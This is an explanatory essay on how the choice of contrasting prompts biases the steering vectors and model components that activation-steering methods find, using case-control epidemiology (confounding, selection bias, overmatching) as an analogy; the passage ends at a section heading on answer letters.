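# How the choice of contrasting prompts biases which model components steering methods find

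## How steering methods turn contrasting prompts into directions and components

Activation steering methods change a language model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To make a model refuse more requests, for example, a researcher records its activations on some texts that show refusal and on others that do not, then subtracts the second set from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations during later conversations tends to produce more refusals. Researchers also use this comparison to locate a behaviour within a model, by searching for the parts whose activations differ most between the two groups of texts.

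Both uses depend on the choice of texts. A *contrast set* consists of positive texts, in which the behaviour is present, and negative texts, in which it is absent. A *contrastive pair* is a positive and a negative text written or chosen to go together. If the positive texts are also longer, or more often take the form of an exam question, the subtraction captures length and exam format along with the behaviour. Properties like these, which differ between texts but are not the behaviour under study, are *nuisance features*. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare people with and without a disease, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

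### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for a token at a given layer is called an *activation*. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers.

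Each layer does two things. Its attention heads, of which there are usually dozens, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's list on its own, and the individual units of this block are the model's neurons. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the two steps as additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, and with $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation of token $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, they are

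$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

In these equations, every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, without overwriting what is already there. Anything a researcher inserts at one layer therefore carries through to all later layers.

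A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that human concepts correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the point along the right direction strengthens the concept. A *steering vector* is such a direction, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen strength. Other methods single out a layer, a head, a neuron, or a learned feature (a recurring pattern of activity that a separately trained network extracts). The general term for all of these, including directions, is *component*.

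### From pairs of prompts to a direction

The simplest recipe needs one pair. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call it activation addition. They take two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the activations at one layer:

$$h_A^{(\ell)} = h_+^{(\ell)} - h_-^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + c\,h_A^{(\ell)}.$$

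The right-hand step happens while the model processes a user's prompt, and the coefficient $c$ sets its strength. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at its best layer in GPT-2-XL. The weakness of this recipe is that it uses only one pair of prompts, so every incidental difference between them enters the vector at full strength instead of being averaged out.

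Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with an answer letter at the end. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents; the positive text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, willingness to accept the change) and the negative text with the other letter. At the position of that letter they compute

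$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{+,i}^{(\ell)} - h_{-,i}^{(\ell)}\big) = \bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}.$$

They argue that because this format keeps the question constant within a pair, the subtraction cancels other confounding variables and leaves the behaviour, although the letters also differ. The second half of the equation rearranges the first to show that the average of the paired differences equals the average positive activation minus the average negative activation, or the *difference of means*. Shuffling the partners at random would therefore give exactly the same vector. Pairing helps only because it tends to make the two halves of the contrast set otherwise alike, and adding more pairs does not remove any other average difference between them.

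The method of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, starts from the same subtraction and summarises it differently. For a concept such as happiness, the model receives a scenario followed by the words "The happiness of the scenario is", and the researchers record the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, a chat model receives one instruction to play an honest person and another to play a dishonest one. They subtract within pairs, scale each difference to the same length, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard procedure that finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads out most:

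$$v = \text{first principal component of } \big\{(-1)^i\,(h_{+,i} - h_{-,i})\big\}.$$

PCA ordinarily subtracts the average before it measures spread, so if all the differences pointed the same way, it would delete the shift the researchers want. Flipping the sign of every second difference prevents this by putting half the points on each side of zero, which makes the shared shift the direction of widest spread. (For concepts, the pairs are random, so both signs occur anyway.) Between 5 and 128 pairs usually suffice, and the procedure needs labels only to decide which end of the line is which and which layer to use. But PCA finds the widest spread whatever its cause, so if the texts in a pair vary more in length than in happiness, the first component may well represent length.

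Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer the mean. Write $D$ for the difference $h_+ - h_-$ within a pair, and suppose the aim is a single vector $v$ that carries each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, in squared distance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|D - \mathbb{E}D\|^2 + \|\mathbb{E}D - v\|^2,$$

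and since $v$ appears only in the last term, the best choice is $v = \mathbb{E}D$, the mean difference. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference reached 90% accuracy in steering refusal on multiple-choice questions, against 64% for a PCA vector and 80% for the weights of a classifier. Their PCA formula omits the alternating signs, which probably accounts for some of its poor showing. The theorem itself is sound, and it holds for any contrast set at all, careless ones included. The mean difference is the optimal route from these negatives to these positives, with every nuisance feature that separates them.

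### Ranking heads, layers and tokens

A direction in the residual stream does not reveal which parts of the model produce it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for the attention heads most closely related to truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. Their contrast set came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which they rearranged into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with a label of true or false. For every head they recorded the activation $x$ at the last token and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation:

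$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, so its output can serve as a probability. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. Probes on many heads were no more accurate than random guessing (50%), while the best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. The researchers ranked the heads by this accuracy, kept the top 48, and shifted only those during generation.

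Li and colleagues used the probe to choose the heads, but its weights $\theta$ were not the most effective direction for steering. Shifting each head along these weights scored at best 34.8% on their combined measure of truthful and informative answers, compared with 30.5% for the unsteered model. Shifting along the difference of means between true and false answers scored 42.3%. A probe's weights describe whatever separates the two groups most cleanly, which need not be what changes the model's output.

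Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so many researchers prefer a measure without one, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5 the order is reversed, so the component still carries information but with the opposite sign. The score can come from a probe or from the activity of a single neuron. *HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it. It uses a separate probe for every head in every layer and compares heads by AUROC, but it measures AUROC on the same texts that trained the probes, which inflates the scores.

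A direction that picks up a nuisance feature may still contain the behaviour, but a nuisance feature can push relevant components out of a ranking. A head that tracks sentence length can displace one that tracks truth, and a researcher who keeps only the top 48 heads then never examines the displaced head. Some heads will also rank highest even if the property isn't concentrated in any of them. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar search, with more flexible probes, for a signal related to the correctness of answers. The top 48 of 960 heads held 15.8% of the predictive signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. The model and target differ from those of Li and colleagues, so this result does not overturn theirs, but it is a reason to use the phrase "the truthfulness heads" with care. High scores are also only correlational evidence, as Zou and colleagues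 point out; a causal claim requires stimulating, suppressing or removing the activity and observing the effect.

The contrast set also affects the choice of layer. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer in turn and kept the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. They measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour in the same multiple-choice format as the pairs, so the format influenced the choice of layer as well as the vector. *TopoSteer* (2026) ties layer choice to the contrast set even more closely by selecting layers according to how faithfully one mean vector represents the difference within every pair. This is a sensible test of whether the average summarises the pairs fairly, but a nuisance feature that shifts all the pairs in the same way would easily pass it.

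The last choice is which token to read. Most recipes use the final one because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention has by then had the chance to bring in information from everything before it. But chat models wrap the user's words in extra tokens that mark whose turn it is, so the last token before the reply often belongs to this template and not to anything the user wrote. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which studies whether models can tell a test from real use, found that reading at a fixed position often landed on padding or end-of-text tokens, so it used the closing bracket of the answer instead. For steering between languages, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that an average over all tokens worked consistently better than the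 last one.

Token position also affects what other information the activations carry. Zou and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model judge which of two scenarios was happier, then put a misleading hint about the answer in the prompt. Accuracy from the last token, which carried information about both the hint and the scenario, fell from 79.2% to 67.8%. Accuracy from the token "happiness" fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

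### A formal email and a casual message

The prompts in a contrastive pair can differ in more than the trait they are meant to isolate. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) builds a steering vector for formality from 50 pairs, one of which contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The first prompt calls for formal writing and the second for casual writing, but the first also asks for an email and the second for a text message to a friend.

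| Property | Formal half | Casual half |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | email | text message |
| Recipient | unstated, presumably a colleague or client | a friend |
| Task | summarise | tell someone about it |
| Subject | business results | how a quarter went, perhaps for the sender personally |
| Word for the style | "professional" | none |
| Likely length of the reply | several paragraphs | a sentence or two |
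| Likely layout of the reply | greeting, figures, sign-off | none of these |
| Length of the prompt | 7 words, nearly 8 letters each on average | 8 words, about 4 letters each |
| Grammar | a participle with a noun as its object | a subordinate clause in the past tense |
| Last word | "performance" | "went" |

Both halves of the pair are short commands in much the same tone, one asking for formal prose and the other for casual prose. The model therefore processes a request for a style rather than an example of it.

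According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two halves of a contrast set often differ in length, grammar, vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and the resulting direction may encode those differences. For example, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age vector for an image generator, built from prompts that contrasted a young woman with an old man. Using the vector to increase age also changed the person's sex.

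Contrasting prompts can be matched more closely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses one template with 100 subjects to produce pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in a single word. This removes almost all the differences in the table above. The emotion and the word for it still change together in every pair, so text pairs of this kind cannot separate the two. The paper also builds vectors from pairs of images, where no such word appears.

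Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a vector that makes text more formal does not necessarily represent formality. To a first approximation, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output is $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Adding any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ to $v$ leaves that effect unchanged, so many different directions work equally well. In their experiments, the difference of means and a PCA vector for formality were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.14 and 0.20 in two models (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Yet a formality classifier found only small differences between the texts they produced.

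The evidence is weaker than the theory, partly because two vectors will also look equivalent if neither moves the classifier very far. In one of the models, adding a random perpendicular vector to the formality vector changed the raw next-token scores almost as much as the steering itself had (a distance of 40.9 against 43.7), which is hard to reconcile with identical outputs. We can still conclude, more narrowly, that a good score on the intended behaviour does not show which direction in the model represents that behaviour, or what else the vector encodes.

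In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models and measured how each usable vector affected the other behaviours. Between a third and a half of the tested combinations showed a significant side effect. About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along a single axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones. Random directions had almost no effect, so the pattern is not noise in the scoring, and response length alone explained at most 19% of it. Ong and colleagues attribute the pattern to real interactions between behaviours inside the models. They may be right, but the pattern could also arise if prompts that call for initiative, thoroughness or empathy tend to call for fuller answers too, and their controls do not rule this out.

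The ambiguity comes from the texts. A formality vector built from the email pair might work well and still largely represent email, colleagues or long answers. Which negative texts would have to be paired with the formal ones for the subtraction to leave little besides formality?

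## What case-control studies teach about choosing comparison prompts

Medical researchers face much the same choice of comparison group when they look for the causes of a rare disease. Following a healthy population until enough people fall ill can take decades, so researchers often start with people who already have the disease, the *cases*, and compare them with people who don't, the *controls*. They then look back at what each group ate, breathed or took as medicine. This design is called a *case-control study*, and the suspected cause is called the *exposure*. Researchers use the controls to estimate how common the exposure would be among the cases if it were unrelated to the disease, so a poor choice of controls can create a false association or hide a real one.

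Researchers usually summarize a case-control study with an odds ratio. If 60 of 100 cases drank coffee, the odds of coffee drinking among the cases are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 40 of 100 controls drank it, their odds are 0.67, and the odds ratio is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association. Researchers use odds because they choose how many sick people to include, so they can't estimate from their data how common the disease is. The odds ratio is still valid because it is the same whether one compares the odds of exposure between sick and healthy people or the odds of disease between exposed and unexposed people. The statistician Jerome Cornfield showed this, as Ngo, Inouye and colleagues (2017) recall in *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*.

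### Asthma drugs and the sickest patients

In the 1980s, researchers in New Zealand reported a higher risk of death among asthma patients who used fenoterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways. Critics replied that doctors tended to prescribe fenoterol to patients with severe asthma, who were more likely to die regardless of the drug. They were describing *confounding*, in which the groups differ in a third factor that affects the outcome, and researchers attribute its effect to the exposure. When the third factor is the medical reason for the treatment, epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras, 2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias in drug studies that rely on medical databases. Thirty-eight mentioned confounding by indication, more than any other form of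 confounding.

Later studies of fenoterol tried to take severity into account. Some then found no association, while others found that it hardly changed. *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack* (Tanihara, Nakamura and colleagues, 2007) examined the question in Japan with 78 patients under 35 who had died of asthma or survived a life-threatening attack. Each had a control of similar age from the same hospital department who had never had such an attack. Severity was strongly related to the outcome, as 38 of the cases had severe asthma compared with 13 of the controls (odds ratio 9.33).

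The results for steroid tablets fit the critics' explanation. The tablets' odds ratio fell from 2.00 to 0.84 after adjustment for severity, presumably because doctors reserved them for patients who were already in danger. Fenoterol's odds ratio rose from 1.14 to 2.18, the opposite of what we would expect if the critics were right. The samples are too small to settle the question for either drug (the 95% interval for fenoterol's adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 8.55).

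The measure of severity also affects the answer. Several of the earlier studies judged severity by hospital admissions in the previous year. If fenoterol itself makes asthma worse, it caused some of those admissions, and adjusting for them would hide part of the harm.

Language model behaviours have triggers too. The requests a chat model refuses are mostly harmful, so comparing refused requests with answered ones also compares harmful requests with harmless ones.

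### Coffee drinkers and hospital patients

In 1981 the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon and colleagues reported a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. They compared 367 cancer patients in Boston and Rhode Island with 643 controls, other hospital patients of the same doctors. Gustafson and McCandless (2010) revisit these data in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*. The odds ratio for drinking at least one cup a day was 2.75 (95% interval 1.66 to 4.55).

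These hospital controls were easy to find, but illness may have led some of them to give up coffee. If so, they drank less coffee than the general population, which made ordinary consumption among the cancer patients look high. Distortion that comes from who enters a study is called *selection bias*. Kenah (2021), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, states that a case-control study avoids it only if the chance of selection does not depend on the exposure among people with the same disease status and the same measured background.

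The numbers don't support blaming the controls for the whole finding. Selection of controls alone could have produced a ratio of 2.75 only if abstainers had been 2.75 times as likely as coffee drinkers to end up as controls. Gustafson and McCandless assumed a weaker link between coffee and selection, based on data that MacMahon's team had cited in its own defence, and their corrected ratio was still 2.12.

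Later research has nevertheless given the finding little support. *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of four cohorts, in which people who drank two or more cups of coffee a day had the same risk as others (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.17). *Coffee and Risk of Pancreatic Cancer* describes the evidence of the past forty years as inconsistent. Several errors may have combined to produce the 1981 result, and Gustafson and McCandless also mention that testing many associations may have produced it by chance.

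In a contrast set, too, the negative texts can distort the comparison even when the positive texts are ordinary. The formality vector from the email pair points away from text messages to friends as much as it points towards formal writing. Kenah cites the principle that controls should be people who would have entered the study as cases if they had fallen ill. By the same reasoning, a formal email should be paired with the text the researcher would have collected if the writer had been casual, which is a casual email to the same colleague about the same quarter.

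Selection can also link two unrelated things. In 1946 Joseph Berkson showed that two diseases can be associated among hospital patients even when they are independent in the population, since either disease can put a person in hospital. Something similar could happen to a contrast set for rudeness. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are rude and 10% are wrong, independently of each other, and that users flag every reply that is rude or wrong and no others. If a researcher collects only flagged replies, 10% of the rude ones will be wrong, but all of the polite ones will be, because users flag polite replies only when they are wrong. The resulting "rudeness" vector would point strongly away from error.

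### Leukaemia and controls who were too similar

A common precaution is *matching*, or choosing controls who share stated properties with the cases, such as age, sex or workplace. Matching can go too far. In *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002) studied workers at British Nuclear Fuels. Earlier studies, which followed the workforce over time, had found more leukaemia among workers with higher radiation doses, but the matched case-control study contradicted them. After examining how the matching factors related to dose, Marsh and colleagues suggested that *overmatching* was a cause. Choosing controls who resembled the cases in those factors had also made the two groups' doses more alike.

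*Leukaemia and low dose radiation*, by McGeoghegan and Binks, gives figures for the same company that show how this can happen. The average yearly dose was 7.65 millisieverts at the Sellafield plant and 2.49 at Springfields, and doses fell over the decades. A control who worked at the same plant in the same years as a case would therefore have received a similar dose, whether or not radiation causes leukaemia. Möhner (2007), in *Risk of Lymphohematopoietic Malignancies in Uranium Miners*, criticised a study of Czech miners on similar grounds. Its researchers had stratified their comparison group by length of employment, and miners accumulate more radiation the longer they work underground.

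The loss is easy to see in paired data, where only pairs that differ in exposure carry information. Meisner, Mooney and Rabinowitz (2019), in *The curse of dimensionality*, reanalysed a study of whether contact with animals had caused severe diarrhoea in 73 Kenyan children. Each was paired with a healthy child of the same sex and similar age from the same or a nearby village. Neighbours may well keep animals in much the same way, and for many kinds of contact few pairs differed. Meisner and colleagues point out that researchers cannot fix bad matching by rerunning the analysis, as they could with a bad statistical adjustment, because they never collected the other controls.

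Steering most closely resembles medical studies in which the exposure is a measured quantity. Ngo and colleagues compared blood levels of interleukin-6 (IL-6), a marker of inflammation, between older patients who became delirious after surgery and patients who did not. They matched the patients into 39 pairs on six factors, including vascular disease, and calculated the difference in IL-6 within each pair. They explain that if vascular disease raises IL-6, both patients in a pair with the disease will have high levels, so the difference between them will be small.

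Whether that is a loss depends on how vascular disease relates to delirium. The subtraction is right to remove any rise in IL-6 that vascular disease causes for reasons unrelated to delirium, but if the inflammation that comes with vascular disease helps cause delirium, the subtraction also removes part of the signal the study is looking for. Ngo and colleagues found little sign of overmatching in their data, but matching did change which patients they studied. Ten of the 49 eligible delirious patients had no suitable match and were excluded, and the share of cases with vascular disease fell from 45% to 38%. A researcher who discards every positive text without a close negative match risks changing the sample in the same way.

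### Texts as patients and prompts as treatments

How well the analogy between patients and prompts fits depends on where the contrast set came from. If researchers collect a model's replies to thousands of requests and sort them into refusals and answers, their work resembles a case-control study. They start from the outcome, look back at the activations, and don't control which requests led to a refusal. Confounding by indication is then a serious danger, because the two groups also differ in whatever prompted the refusals.

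Other contrast sets resemble an experiment. Zou and colleagues told a model to play an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in another. Because they decided which prompt received which instruction, no hidden reason lay behind the assignment. But the instruction names a trait, assigns a role and changes the prompt's wording all at once. Similarly, if one group in a drug trial received a pill, a new diet and weekly visits from a nurse while the other received nothing, the trial would measure only the combined effect of all three.

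A single label can also cover several treatments, which epidemiologists call compound treatments. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, warn that this makes causal effects hard to estimate even in randomised trials. "Formal writing" is such a label. One researcher might ask for legal letters and another for business emails, and they would get different vectors for what they both call formality.

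The roles in the analogy also change from one bias to another. In the coffee study, the disease corresponds to the model's behaviour and coffee to the activation. In the asthma dispute, the prescription corresponds to the behaviour, the severity of the asthma to the trigger, and the patient's outcome to the activation.

Cornfield's symmetry also fails for activations, which vary continuously, because it applies only to exposures that are either present or absent. Ngo and colleagues distinguish the typical difference in IL-6 between delirious and other patients from the change in the odds of delirium per unit of IL-6. A difference of means is the first kind of quantity. It measures how activations differ when a behaviour is present, but not how much more likely the behaviour becomes when someone raises the activation.

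### How much of the vector is format

A simple model gives the size of the bias. Let $b$ equal 1 for a text with the behaviour and 0 for a text without it, and let $f$ equal 1 for a text in exam format and 0 for ordinary chat. Suppose that the behaviour shifts the activation by a vector $u$, that exam format shifts it by $w$, and that the two together add a further shift $q$, their interaction:

$$h = \mu + b\,u + f\,w + b f\,q + \text{noise}.$$

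Write $p_+$ for the share of positive texts in exam format and $p_-$ for the share of negative texts. Apart from noise, the average positive activation is $\mu + u + p_+ w + p_+ q$ and the average negative activation is $\mu + p_- w$, so that

$$\bar h_+ - \bar h_- = u + (p_+ - p_-)\,w + p_+\,q.$$

The difference of means equals the behaviour effect, plus the format imbalance times the format effect, plus a share of the interaction.

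Suppose there is no interaction, $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the behaviour effect has size 1, and the format effect has size 3. If 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative texts are in exam format, the imbalance is 0.8 and the vector is (1, 2.4), with behaviour as the first coordinate. Its cosine similarity to the pure behaviour direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 2.4^2} = 0.38$. If 55% of the positive texts and 45% of the negative texts are in exam format, the imbalance is 0.1, the vector is (1, 0.3), and the cosine similarity is 0.96.

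| Exam format among positives / negatives | Imbalance | Vector (behaviour, format) | Cosine with behaviour | Share of squared length due to format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 55% / 45% | 0.1 | (1, 0.3) | 0.96 | 8% |
| 67% / 33% | 0.33 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 50% |
| 75% / 25% | 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | 0.55 | 69% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.8 | (1, 2.4) | 0.38 | 85% |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 90% |

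The same arithmetic applies to the search for components. Suppose one attention head responds only to the behaviour, with an effect of 1, and another responds only to format, with an effect of 3. Between the two halves of the contrast set, the first head's average activity differs by 1, and the second's differs by 3 times the format imbalance. A ranking by mean difference therefore puts the format head first when the imbalance exceeds one third.

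The imbalance at which the format head overtakes the behaviour head depends on the measure. If both heads have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the behaviour head has an AUROC of 0.76 and the format head has an AUROC of about 0.5 plus 0.48 times the imbalance, so the format head overtakes at an imbalance of about 0.54. At 90% against 10%, the format head has an AUROC of 0.89 and scores higher on both measures.

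Interactions are harder to remove than imbalance. If the behaviour's effect inside the model is $u$ in chat and $u + q$ in exams, a perfectly balanced contrast set yields the average, $u + \tfrac{1}{2}q$. This may be a reasonable summary of that mixture of formats, but a researcher who uses the vector only in chat will add half of the exam-specific signal $q$ each time.

### Why matching does more for prompts than for patients

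In the formula, the format term disappears when the two shares are equal, but matching in a case-control study does not control confounding by itself. Rothman (2006), in *Thrombosis after Travel*, explains this and adds that matching biases the result towards no effect if the matching factors are related to the exposure. His example is a study that used patients' partners as controls to test whether long journeys cause blood clots. Partners tend to travel together, so the controls' travel resembled the patients' more than a random sample's would have. The investigators had to correct for this with an analysis that took the pairs into account.

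In the data from Tanihara and colleagues, ignoring the matched pairs roughly halves the odds ratio. Without the pairing, the odds of severe asthma are 38 to 40 among the cases and 13 to 65 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 4.75. The matched analysis uses only the pairs in which exactly one member had severe asthma. The published figures imply that that member was the case in 28 pairs and the control in 3, and 28/3 is the reported ratio of 9.33.

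The difference of means is the same whether or not the data are analyzed in pairs. Severe asthma was 32 percentage points more common among the cases (49% against 17%), and the pairs give the same figure, (28 − 3)/78 = 0.32. Balancing an additive nuisance feature therefore cancels it from a difference of means without further correction. Matching works similarly in cohort studies, which start with exposed and unexposed people and follow them forward. Suzuki and colleagues explain that matching in these studies prevents confounding by the matched factors.

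Overmatching can still happen with prompts. Suppose the behaviour effect has two parts, $u = m + r$, and the researcher matches on a property that produces $m$. Both halves of the contrast set then contain $m$, so subtracting one from the other leaves only $r$. A ranking of heads would miss every head that contributes only to $m$. Researchers run this risk when they compare nearly identical prompts to find the heads behind name completion.

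### When format varies at random within pairs

Researchers might hope to avoid the problem by letting format vary at random. Suppose that every text in the contrast set, positive or negative, has an even chance of being an exam question. The difference within pair $i$ is then

$$D_i = u + s_i\,w,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if only the positive text is an exam question, −1 if only the negative text is, and 0 if the two share a format. These values have probabilities of one quarter, one quarter and one half. Their average is zero, so on average the difference of means is exactly $u$.

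The first principal component can still be the format direction. The method of Zou and colleagues flips the sign of every second difference, so the behaviour contributes +1 or −1 in every pair, with a mean square of 1. Format contributes +3 or −3 in half of the pairs and nothing in the rest, with a mean square of 4.5. The first component is the direction with the larger spread, which here is format. With these probabilities, this happens whenever the format effect is more than $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.4) times the behaviour effect.

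Without the alternating signs, PCA would lose the behaviour's constant shift and select format, however small the effect of format. If the two prompts in every pair share a format, $s_i$ is always zero and the sign-flipped version recovers the behaviour. The mean only requires the two halves of the contrast set to have the same mix of formats overall, but PCA requires the prompts in each pair to have the same format.

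Im and Li found a real case of this failure in their data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction from its developers. The positive and negative texts differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, which is the direction of greatest spread. Steering with the PCA vector reached 68% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% for the difference of means. Im and Li did not establish what the PCA vector represented, so the nuisance feature is unknown.

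Random variation also makes the mean less accurate. Suzuki and colleagues distinguish confounding in expectation, which random assignment removes, from realised confounding, the accidental imbalance left in a particular sample. With 50 pairs, the accidental imbalance in format is typically about 0.1, which in the example above gives a vector of roughly (1, 0.3). With five pairs, the imbalance is about 0.32, and nearly half of the vector's squared length comes from format. Giving both halves the same number of exam questions removes this error and has no downside.

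### Why empty cells make separation impossible

Imbalance alone does not prevent a researcher from recovering the behaviour. Two properties, each present or absent, make four combinations, which have the following average activations in the simple model.

| | Exam format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | $\mu + u + w + q$ | $\mu + u$ |
| Behaviour absent | $\mu + w$ | $\mu$ |

In the contrast set with 90% against 10%, all four cells contain texts, so a researcher can obtain $u$ by subtracting the bottom right cell from the top right one, even though the simple difference of means had a cosine of only 0.38 with $u$. The same table yields $w$ and $q$. The two small cells make the estimates noisier, but more texts reduce that noise.

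This fails if every positive text is an exam question and every negative text is a chat message. Only the top left and bottom right cells then contain texts, and the only available difference is $u + w + q$. The data fit equally well if the behaviour accounts for the whole sum, if format does, or if they share it in any proportion. Adding more texts to the same two cells would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate its parts.

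Statisticians call two labels *aliased* when they agree on every example, so that the data can't show which one a method has learned. A probe trained on texts whose format always matches the target label may be perfectly accurate, and will remain so on held-out texts with the same pairing, even if it responds only to format. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a subgroup contains only cases or only controls. Meisner and colleagues describe the purpose of matching in case-control studies as preventing such subgroups.

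The researcher can fill one of the empty cells with exam questions that lack the behaviour. Comparing the two exam cells then gives $u + q$, the effect of the behaviour within exams. Its effect in chat remains unknown unless we assume no interaction, which may be reasonable but cannot be tested with only these three cells.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

If the proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath holds, steering a model with a vector might not reveal whether the vector contains a large format component. As in the formality example, if the matrix $J$ turns a direction into zero, a researcher can add that direction to the steering vector without changing the output, which here means the scores of all possible next tokens.

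The proof relies on two conditions that may not hold. The first is that the model is approximately linear near the current activation, which is accurate only for weak steering because the error grows with the square of the steering strength. The proof also requires $J$ to map at least one nonzero direction to zero. A model with 4,096 activation entries has a vocabulary of at least tens of thousands of tokens, so $J$ has far more rows than columns, and nothing guarantees that such a direction exists.

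The matrix $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt, so the added direction must be one that $J$ maps to zero for every prompt. Their proof in effect assumes that such a shared direction exists, but each prompt could have its own directions that $J$ maps to zero without any of them working for all prompts.

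As evidence that most directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how the activations of 200 prompts spread out. In the Llama model, about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions contained nearly all of the variation. But directions in which activations vary little may still affect the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the low-variation directions are the ones with no effect. If they recorded one activation per prompt, as their set-up suggests, the 200 points could span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would have shown no variation in any model with 4,096 dimensions.

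Their steering results are mixed. Across five traits and two models, the cosine between the difference of means and the PCA vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet a classifier for the trait gave the steered texts similar scores, differing by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. When they added random perpendicular vectors to the difference of means, most gaps were smaller still. One test gave gaps of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

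Adding the perpendicular vector caused large changes in next-token scores in all ten combinations of trait and model, not only in the formality example. These changes were 54% to 105% as large as those from the steering itself, and the trait classifiers mostly did not detect them.

A weaker version of the claim holds without such zero directions. Suppose researchers judge a vector by a single formality score on each of 100 test prompts. For small changes to the vector, keeping each score constant rules out at most one direction, so the vector can still change in at least 3,996 of its 4,096 dimensions without affecting any score. Good results on the target behaviour therefore leave the vector almost entirely undetermined.

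The contrast set determines which of these candidate vectors is chosen. For a given set of texts, layer and token position, the difference of means is a single vector, which includes nuisance features. Those features may have no visible effect on the test prompts but still matter on other prompts, because $J$ changes with the prompt. For example, a formality vector with a large exam component might make chat replies more formal, as intended, but also change the model's answers to exam questions.

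## Answer letters in multiple-choice prompts

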